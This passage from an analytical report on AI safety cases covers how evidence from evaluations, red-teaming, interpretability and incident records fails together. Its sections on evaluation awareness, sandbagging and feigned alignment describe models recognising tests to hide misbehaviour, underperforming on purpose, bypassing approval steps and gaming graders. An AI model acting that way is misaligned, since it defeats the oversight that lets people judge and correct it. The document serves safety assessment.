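The network can also represent weaknesses that affect both legs. Bloomfield and Rushby adapt it to show how a specification affects the program, the tests and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether a test output is correct. With their invented numbers, an incorrect program passes the tests 33% of the time, partly because the oracle is unreliable, and a correct one passes 98.5% of the time. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio (incorrect to correct) of about 1/3. If developers test only after finding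 the specification suitable for testing, the ratio falls to about 1/7, which makes a pass stronger evidence that the program is correct.

Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when all its evidence is favourable. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a developer's tests for sabotage and its formal check of the model both rely on the same written definition of sabotage. There is a 10% chance that this definition leaves out the behaviour that matters.

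If the definition is sound, all safe models pass the tests, but only 5% of dangerous ones do. The formal check is difficult, so only 30% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones pass it. If the definition is too narrow, every model passes both the tests and the formal check. The prior probability of danger is again 10%.

| Evidence | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Formal check succeeds | 5.4% |
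| Model passes the tests | 1.6% |
| Both | 3.0% |

The successful check lowers the risk estimate when it is the only evidence, but it nearly doubles the estimate for someone who already knows that the model passed the tests. Even safe models usually fail the check when the definition is sound, so a success suggests that the definition is too narrow. The probability that it is too narrow rises from 11% after the tests to 29% after both results. If it is too narrow, the test result is also worthless as evidence of safety.

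The effect disappears if the two legs rely on separately written definitions, each with its own 10% chance of being too narrow, and the same two results then reduce the risk to 0.8%. It also disappears if the formal check is easy enough for 95% of safe models to pass under a sound definition, and the risk then falls to 1.2%. A developer should therefore ask whether a flaw in something both results rely on would better explain a surprising success before counting it as further evidence of safety. Littlewood and Wright left open whether the problem arises when real experts assess real systems.

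### Assurance 2.0: soundness before probability

In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, assessors try to decide whether an argument makes sense before anyone calculates how confident to be in it. They break the main safety claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. At each step, they check whether the smaller claims imply the larger one. They write any condition the step needs as a separate "sideclaim", for example that the tests represent real use.

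Next, reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons a claim, a piece of evidence or a step might be wrong. The developer must answer each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Assessors wait until then to estimate their confidence in each claim and calculate their confidence in the conclusion.

The original method had two rules for calculating confidence in an argument that needs every claim to be true. The product rule multiplies the confidences in the claims, which is correct if the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. This gives a lower bound on confidence whether or not the claims are independent, because the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of each claim's chance of being false.

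Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both rules lower confidence as claims are added, even if the added claims make the argument more thorough. The reason a step has several claims also has little effect on the result. Their 2025 report therefore uses different calculations for different kinds of step. The table shows the results of these calculations for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

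| Relation between the claims | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| All are needed, and each builds on the ones before | Product of conditional confidences (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | Average | 85% |
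| One covers everything that the others cover | Maximum | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and they fail independently | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

The same three confidences give anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the claims are related. An assessor who chooses the wrong relation can make a larger error than one who misjudges a claim by several percentage points. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network for steps with more complicated dependencies. They suggest trying several possibilities when assessors can't tell how claims are correlated, to see whether the answer changes much.

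### Seven components and fifty simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues used the earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to assess the draft cyber misuse case. They examined the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depended on three others, that the developer would detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five and shut the model down within one more. The argument's seven components were the evidence for each of these three claims, a sideclaim for each and a final sideclaim that the steps would follow one another without delay.

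With illustrative confidences of 60% to 90% in the components, the product rule gave only 17% confidence in the seven-day claim, and the sum-of-doubts rule gave zero. Under either rule, 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% in each of the seven components, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. A case with 100 necessary components would need about 99.95% confidence in each to reach the same 95%.

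Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined this example and concluded that multiplying the confidences in the three main claims is right, because each step depends on the success of the one before and the confidences already allow for this. The argument therefore still fails under their revised method.

Barrett and colleagues caution that the result applies to an argument in which every component must hold, and that several diverse arguments for the same claim might give more confidence. The gain could be large, as with the three arguments about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, but few developers could show that three arguments about one model fail independently. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks require.

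They also tried using a panel of language models to estimate the individual probabilities. They assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy estimated a probability, received a summary of the panel's answers and could then revise its own. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final estimate gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed little between rounds.

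On 100 resolved Metaculus questions, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, but its answers were less extreme. Good calibration alone doesn't show that forecasts are informative, because someone who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in the cyber safety case. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model would scheme to resist the fine-tuning that evaluators use to reveal its abilities. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, with standard deviations of four to seven percentage points.

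This shows that the method is repeatable, but not that it is accurate. All 50 "experts" have the same training and probably share many errors, so the effective number of sources may be close to one. Letting the copies see one another's answers and giving more weight to consistent ones can produce agreement without adding information. The panel tended to disagree more on the forecasting questions it got wrong, which is some evidence that its disagreement was informative. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining language models with human experts, which would at least add people with different knowledge.

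### NASA's review and the replies

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve such techniques for NASA. Most of the papers proposing them offered a worked example with a plausible answer as their main evidence. Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs to these examples and got implausible answers for nine techniques. The other three had no worked example suitable for this test.

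In one case, an argument covered 21 hazards. When strong evidence showed that the developer had not dealt with one of them, the overall safety score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the problem. When Graydon and Holloway then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08.

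Another technique gave about 90% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86% when the assessor was only 0.1% sure.

Only two of the techniques had been studied with people. In one study, 31 master's students assessed a few example arguments, and in the other, 21 safety experts gave their opinion of the technique. Graydon and Holloway concluded that, without better evidence, nobody should rely on these calculations to approve a critical system. They proposed checking whether different assessors get similar results, whether acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents.

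Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids the counterexamples because reviewers check soundness before calculating anything, and would reject an argument with an uncontrolled hazard or an almost certainly incomplete hazard list. The method also multiplies by confidence that the list is complete, so doubt about completeness lowers the result in proportion. If assessors weight each hazard by its share of the risk, as the method allows, describing several hazards as one need not change the result.

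This answer works better for extreme cases than for moderate ones. Suppose an argument has twenty equally important claims, with 95% confidence in nineteen and 60% in the last. Reviewers might accept the weak claim as probably true, and the 93% average would hide it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assigning numbers helps to expose such claims, but a decision-maker would need to see the individual numbers as well as the average.

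Their reply also doesn't supply the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for. It relies on reasoning and examples, not on a comparison with accident records or a trial with assessors. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the numbers as secondary and use them mainly to compare arguments and decide where more work would help.

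### Finding what the evidence has in common

Most safety cases are structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches. This structure can hide a weakness that affects several branches. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, became interested in the problem after engineers found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. That cast doubt on every test they had run with it, throughout the safety case.

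Their solution is to label each piece of evidence with the people and equipment behind it. A program can then reduce confidence in everything that shares a label and recalculate the result. They tried this on an example safety case for a train control system, with 42 pieces of evidence. The program flagged one reviewer for approving a 29-page report less than three hours after its submission. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports. Doubting all her approvals reduced confidence in the main safety claim by 68%.

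An AI developer could label its evidence in the same way, recording which version of the model each team tested, where the prompts came from, who or what graded the answers and which assumptions the result depends on. In the running example, the evaluations and the red-teaming would both be labelled "model does not recognise tests". If that assumption failed and made both results worthless, the estimate from full multiplication would rise from 0.09% to 1.8%. Losing only the interpretability result would raise it to 0.18%. The developer would therefore learn more by checking whether the model can recognise tests than by improving the probe.

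## Measurements of how AI safety tests fail together

Labelling the evidence in a safety case shows which results rest on the same assumption, but not how likely that assumption is to be false. Four assumptions matter most for AI models because several lines of evidence depend on each. They are that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, that the tests revealed everything it can do, that the AI systems grading and monitoring it are reliable, and that the testers looked for the right dangers. The table gives rough judgements of how much each line of evidence depends on each assumption, based on how developers usually gather that kind of evidence.

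| Assumption | Evaluations | Red-teaming | Interpretability | Incident record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaves in tests as in use | Heavily | Heavily | Partly: researchers often examine it during tests | Little |
| Tests drew out its full abilities | Heavily | Heavily | Little, when the search is for hidden aims | Partly: users may not have found every ability |
| AI graders and monitors are sound | Heavily, if AI scores the answers | Partly | Partly: AI often interprets the readings | Heavily, if AI monitors flag the incidents |
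| Testers looked for the right dangers | Heavily | Partly: attackers can improvise | Heavily for probes, which look for a chosen concept | Little, if the harm is visible |

At least two of the four lines of evidence rely heavily on each assumption, but no assumption supports all four. The developer's four clean results are therefore stronger evidence than one result but weaker than four independent ones. Measurements can narrow that range for some of the assumptions.

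### Telling tests from real use

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked leading models which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the top scores among nine models as 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents (models that carry out tasks using tools).

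Li and colleagues ran a similar exercise with 746 transcripts and 12 newer models. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. Small differences between models mean little, because a poor choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. The scores also measure only what a model can tell when asked, not whether it would consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

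A model with a score of 0.89 could still hide something by behaving well whenever it was in doubt. If its ratings of tests and of real conversations follow normal distributions with the same spread, it could misbehave in 9% of real conversations while misbehaving in only one test in a thousand. It would then have about a 90% chance of getting through a hundred independent tests. With a score of 0.76 and the same rate of misbehavior in tests, it could misbehave in only about 2% of real conversations.

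Models often mention, without prompting, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a rise in this rate from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for the later Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a report published with the model, gives an example from a simulated pharmacy task. The model found that a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner was about to be dispensed with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, it called this "a classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out what the test's designers would consider correct.

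A model may recognise tests even if it never mentions them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied distinguished evaluation from deployment somewhere in their internal layers.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 in three ways. Researchers used probes to look for patterns of internal activity associated with being tested or watched. They also used a natural language autoencoder, which turns internal activity into written descriptions, and measured how often those descriptions mentioned a test. Finally, they asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test.

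All three methods could distinguish Anthropic's test scenarios from real use, but their results agreed only weakly. For scenarios built from real coding sessions, the probes gave readings similar to those for real use, but the other two methods gave much higher readings. A developer that used only the probes might have concluded that these scenarios were realistic enough.

The researchers then weakened the internal patterns that the probes had used and reran 200 test scenarios, favouring ones in which the model often mentioned being tested. Weakening a pattern derived from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when watched had the clearest effect. It significantly reduced mentions of testing and significantly increased misaligned behaviour. The model more often accepted claims of authority that it couldn't verify and bypassed approval steps. Self-preservation and power-seeking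 stayed rare. In the most affected transcripts, the model often noticed a problem in its reasoning and went ahead anyway.

Anthropic describes the increases as modest, and lower awareness may not explain all of them. As a control, the researchers weakened five unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a sentence about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. This changed the rate of misaligned behaviour by a comparable or smaller amount. The other two awareness patterns had small or inconsistent effects. The experiment suggests that the tests understated misbehaviour somewhat, but it doesn't measure the chance that a dangerous model would pass every test by recognising it, which sets the minimum for the risk estimate. The model studied had no known hidden aims, so the results are weak evidence of how a model with such aims would use its ability to recognise tests.

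Anthropic also trusts its tests because earlier Claude models behaved in use broadly as the tests had predicted. An incident record is most valuable for checking whether models behave in use much as they do in tests, since evaluations and red-teaming both depend on that assumption. The check is weaker for a new model that is better than its predecessors at recognising tests.

### Abilities that the tests failed to draw out

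Tests can understate a model's abilities because the testers used poor prompts or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Monitors can miss sandbagging. To look for it in Mythos 5, Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. Researchers then read the nine transcripts with suspicious scores and found no concerning sandbagging by the final model. A version trained without the usual restrictions had sometimes considered refusing, and in two transcripts it had chosen not to try very hard to evade the screening of DNA orders.

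A transcript check that finds no sandbagging is reassuring only if reading transcripts would have exposed a sandbagging model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this with a blind exercise led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models for a blue team to investigate. Two sandbagged, scoring below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes.

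The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and one of the two sandbaggers, so the only model it didn't flag was dangerous. Sandbagging was hardest to see when the red team had trained a model to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made its transcripts look like those of a model that lacked ability.

In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging, and the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

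A developer that only wants to know what its model can do doesn't have to identify sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on examples from the test itself, which removes the underperformance whatever its cause. This strengthens both the evaluations and the red-teaming, because it makes the assumption they share more likely to hold. The training may work less well on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own than on a password-locked model, since a password lock may be easier to undo. Training on examples from other tests didn't work even on the password-locked models.

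### AI graders that make the same mistakes

Anthropic's sandbagging check also relied on one Claude model to grade another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake, using two sets of multiple-choice results. The first set covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The second set covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

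Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. Some of the agreement may come from wrong answers that would tempt any reader, or from errors in the answer key, but either would also mislead a panel of AI graders.

Shared mistakes affect grading because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers to 8,707 questions. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For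 example, the largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they improve.

Adding a judge from another company helps less than adding an independent judge would. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges.

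A second judge catches fewer of the first judge's errors when their errors are correlated. Suppose each judge is wrong on 8% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.6% of items. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8%, so the second judge repeats about 60% of the first one's errors. Adding the second judge cuts the share of undetected errors by a factor of 1.7, rather than 12.5.

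A weaker judge may catch more of a leading judge's errors than a second leading judge would. The errors of leading judges and of small, freely downloadable ones had a correlation of only 0.07, and a small judge that is right 66% of the time would repeat about 45% of the leading judge's errors. However, it would also dispute about a third of the correct verdicts, and someone would have to review all those disagreements.

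The results were worse on 300 pairs from a set of safety judgements. The same three leading judges were right 71% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, so it was less accurate than picking one of the three judges at random.

Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable than they look. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong, far more than if the judges had erred independently. Using a different kind of judge may not solve this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, another type of AI grader.

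### Dangers that the testers did not look for

A test for one kind of misbehaviour can miss another, and it can also distract the people or systems running the next test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model with one set of tools at a time, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

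One of the extra tools was a set of transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that turns short instructions into long test conversations. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. With these transcripts, the agent's success rate fell to 30.9%. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as before, and half of them asked follow-up questions about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. This is a reason to keep safety teams apart while they gather evidence, as well as when they state their probabilities.

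The Petri transcripts did help with some behaviours, as the table shows.

| Hidden behaviour | Found by conversation alone | Found with Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 attempts | 41 of 64 attempts |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 attempts | 37 of 64 attempts |

If attempts on the same behaviour are independent, two attempts by conversation alone would both miss 27% of these cases. One attempt of each kind would miss 15%, slightly fewer than if the two methods' failures were unrelated. Littlewood and Miller predicted this benefit for methods with different weaknesses. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours to illustrate the contrast, so the benefit is probably smaller across all 14. Two attempts with Petri would also miss about 15%, because that method does fairly well on both behaviours.

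AuditBench can measure such gaps because its makers know what they planted. A developer cannot list the dangers its testers overlooked, and may learn of one only when something unexpected happens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, discusses possible blind spots in its automated audit. It also raises the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

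### Whether interpretability finds what behavioural tests miss

Interpretability should count as a separate line of evidence if it finds dangers that behavioural tests miss. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the first well-known trial of this in 2025. Four teams investigated a model without knowing that it had been trained to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data as well as converse with it, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. This suggests that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

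In AuditBench, the three best tools were behavioural, with success rates of 52% to 58%. They used another AI model to write many varied prompts, such as ones that made the target continue a piece of text or invent the user's next message. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

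Two hidden behaviours show what each approach can add. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts by conversation alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable concepts, because the tool pointed to concepts such as AI governance. But two of the behavioural tools led to success in 15 attempts. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. No interpretability tool helped the agent discover this, but making the model invent users' messages exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts, because many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

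In these cases, interpretability found things that ordinary conversation missed, but nothing that the best behavioural tools missed. The evidence for interpretability was stronger in the sandbagging exercise. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many tests, while transcripts and prompting had been much less useful. But the probes also raised false alarms about harmless models with odd habits, and the blue team found the readings hard to trust.

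Anthropic's study of Mythos 5 has an example from ordinary training, with no planted flaw. In some coding exercises, the natural language autoencoder often showed the model representing the system that would grade its work, and sometimes how to satisfy it. The model almost never mentioned this in writing, and a monitor that read its reasoning flagged far fewer cases. Probes supported the finding, but sparse autoencoders did not detect it, so a developer with no other interpretability tool would have missed it. The habit was fairly harmless. Weakening it mainly changed how the model presented its work, such as how often it drew attention to its own good conduct.

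These results fit the running example's weak likelihood ratio of 1/2 better than the 1/20 that the best probe results would justify. They can't confirm 1/2, because every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show how often each tool would raise a false alarm about a harmless model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours would also find ones that arise naturally.

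### Training methods that fail under the same conditions

The methods that developers use to make models safe also share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven such methods against seven conditions that could make them fail.

Three of the seven methods are cheap and fit easily into current practice. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another on a different AI's ratings, and the third on guidance from a weaker supervisor. The table compares them with debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal patterns directly.

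| Condition | Three cheap methods | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to bear the cost | Safe | Unclear | Safe |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | Safe |
| The model learns early to feign good behaviour | May fail | Safe | May fail |
| AI systems collude | May fail, except with human ratings | May fail | Safe |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | Safe |
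| Checking work is as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | Safe |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to use | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Using all three cheap methods therefore adds little protection against most of these conditions, while debate and representation engineering each work under most of the conditions that make the other fail. The other two methods have fewer weaknesses but cost more. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and the other is training a model on tasks that people have broken into simpler parts. Scientist AI is the only one of the seven that does not depend on good behaviour carrying over from training to use.

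The comparison is a reasoned judgement that Dung and Mai call exploratory. It covers methods for making models safe, not tests of whether they are safe. Two methods that share a failure condition don't necessarily both fail every time it occurs.

Safety training and evaluations can fail for the same reason, because a model that feigns good behaviour may remain dangerous through training and then pass the evaluations. Suppose 10% of dangerous models would feign good behaviour, and training makes 80% of the others safe but none of the feigning models. Training then makes 72% of the dangerous models safe, but the share of the remaining dangerous models that feign good behaviour rises from 10% to 36%. A trained model is much less likely to be dangerous, but a clean test result is weaker evidence that it is safe. A developer that estimates the chance of shared failure from untrained or lightly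 trained models would therefore underestimate it for fully trained ones.

### Measured and guessed dependences

Correlated errors among AI graders are the best-measured of these dependences. The measurements come mostly from questions with known answers, however, and graders may share more or fewer errors on transcripts of concealed misconduct. Researchers have also measured how well models recognise tests, and how suppressing that awareness changes one model's behaviour. AuditBench and the sandbagging exercise show which tools find which planted flaws.

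The 20% chance of shared failure in the running example is still a guess, as are the chance that a dangerous model would use its awareness to pass every test and the chance that every team overlooked the same danger. None of these studies measured how much the incident record overlaps with the other three lines of evidence.

Researchers could replace some of the guesswork by running evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability on the same large set of models with planted behaviours, some dangerous and some harmless, and counting how many of the dangerous models pass all three. If 11 of 56 dangerous models passed, the true share would probably be between 11% and 32%. If the incident record would also miss those models, and the results were otherwise independent, the estimate in the running example would be between 1.3% and 3.5%. That estimate could still be too low for a real model because,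 as Sheshadri and colleagues warn, planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training.

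## The incident record as evidence

In the running example, a clean incident record has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. A real record may be much stronger or much weaker evidence than that, depending partly on how many uses it covers and partly on whether anyone would have noticed an incident. Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug causes no serious side effects in a trial, and they have a simple rule for taking the number of patients into account.

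### The rule of three

Suppose a model causes a certain harm with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance that *n* uses pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand uses without an incident give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the incident rate, and a million give three in a million. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that it appeared in the medical literature as early as 1975.

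The bound means that if *p* were above 3/*n*, at least 95% of records this long would contain an incident. It doesn't mean that *p* has a 95% chance of being below 3/*n*. Converting the bound into a probability that the model is dangerous requires a prior.

### The chance of noticing an incident

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. Let *q* be the chance that someone notices an incident when it happens. Each use then produces a noticed incident with probability *pq*. The rule of three limits *pq* to 3/*n*, so the bound on the rate of actual incidents is

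*p* ≈ 3/(*nq*)

Suppose a model has had a million conversations without a known incident, but users and monitors would notice only one incident in a hundred (*q* = 0.01). The upper bound on the incident rate rises from three in a million to three in ten thousand. At that rate, the million conversations would have contained about 300 incidents that nobody noticed. A clean record of any length is compatible with up to about 3/*q* hidden incidents.

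The likelihood ratio also depends on *q*. If a safe model never causes the harm and a dangerous one causes it with probability *p*, the ratio for a clean record is (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. For a dangerous model that would cause ten incidents in a million uses, the ratio is about 1/22,000 if every incident would be noticed, 1/2.7 if *q* is 10%, and 1/1.1 if *q* is 1%. The 1/3 in the running example is right if a dangerous model would have caused about 1.1 noticed incidents by now.

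A developer who is unsure about *q* can't just use its average. If *q* is equally likely to be 0 or 20%, using the average of 10% gives a ratio of 1/2.7, but accounting for both possibilities gives 1/1.8. The possibility that nobody could have noticed an incident limits how low the ratio can go, just as a shared assumption does when combining several tests.

### Starting from the worst prior

When a record contains few or no incidents, the risk estimate depends heavily on the prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that assessors who fill in a complete prior for convenience risk "dangerously unsound reasoning". Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to avoid this. Assessors state only the beliefs they are willing to defend, then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic estimate.

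*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with an expert who makes only one claim about a system's probability of failure. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that the system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the chance that the system always fails. The probability of failure on the next use is then about 1%, a thousand times the claimed limit.

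One clean use is enough to rule out a system that always fails, so the worst prior changes as the record grows. In the running example, suppose the developer will assert only that there is a 90% chance the model would never cause the harm. The other 10% could belong to a dangerous model with any rate *p*. After *n* clean uses, the probability of at least one incident in the next *m* uses is

0.1 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

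The worst value of *p* is low enough that the harm could be absent from the record so far, but high enough that it could appear later. The table gives the worst case after a million clean uses.

| Future uses | Worst rate of harm | Probability of at least one incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 4 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 2.6% |
| 10 million | 1 in 4 million | 7.3% |

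A million uses without an incident are reassuring about the next use, but much less reassuring about the next ten million. In the last row, the clean record lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 8%.

The worst rate differs from row to row, so an assessor has to find it again for each question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that reusing the worst prior from another question always makes the result too optimistic. Here, using the first row's rate to answer the last row's question gives 3.8%, about half the correct figure.

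*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way to apply these bounds to self-driving cars. The operator starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe driving accumulates, which limits the harm while the evidence is weakest. An AI developer could do the same. If each stage no more than doubles the total number of uses, the worst-case chance of an incident during that stage stays at 2.6%.

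### When past uses differ from future ones

These calculations assume that future uses will be like past ones. A million uses may consist almost entirely of homework, emails and routine coding. If only 200 of them gave the model a real opportunity to do serious damage, the bound for that kind of use is 3/200, or 1.5%, rather than three in a million. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to separate age groups for the same reason. The high-stakes uses may also be hard to count, because a developer may not know which ones a model would treat as an opportunity.

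The stakes can affect how a model behaves as well as how much damage it could do. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that a model might misbehave only when it has enough leverage to gain a lot. If so, a clean record from ordinary work, even one covering billions of uses, would be almost worthless as evidence of how the model would behave with that leverage.

If a filter blocks harmful requests, a clean incident record is evidence about the model and the filter together. It doesn't show what would happen if the developer relaxed the filter or a customer used the model without it.

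The hardest change to allow for is a new model. Even if everyone agrees that it is at least as safe as the old one, using the old model's prior can make it look safer than it is, because an improvement can make a fault rarer and therefore harder to rule out. Suppose the old model was equally likely to be harmless or to cause harm once in 100 uses. With that prior, a thousand clean uses of the new model would almost rule out the second possibility, leaving a risk of about 4 in 10 million on the next use. But if the new model has improved so that the harm, if it exists, occurs once in 1,000 uses, a thousand clean uses are much weaker evidence against it, and the risk on the next use is about 3 in 10,000, or about 600 times as high.

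### Reporting bias in public databases

Public databases of AI incidents depend mainly on news stories and on people who choose to submit reports. For an incident to appear, someone has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system and have a reason to make it public. Harm inside a company may meet none of these conditions. The databases also rarely record how many uses went well, so researchers usually can't calculate an incident rate from them.

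Comparisons between developers are misleading because their incidents become public at different rates. Suppose one developer's models cause ten incidents and half of them become public, while another's cause forty and 5% become public. The database will contain five incidents for the first developer and two for the second. A company that searches its own records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. The database can also overrepresent some incidents, since a famous product attracts more reporters and a dramatic failure may generate several entries.

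According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. It recommends the rule of three instead, even though this can overstate how common a reaction is. An AI incident database can show that a kind of harm is possible, and often how it happened. The absence of reports about a model is weak evidence that it is safe, unless most people who saw an incident would have reported it.

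### The intrusions of 2026

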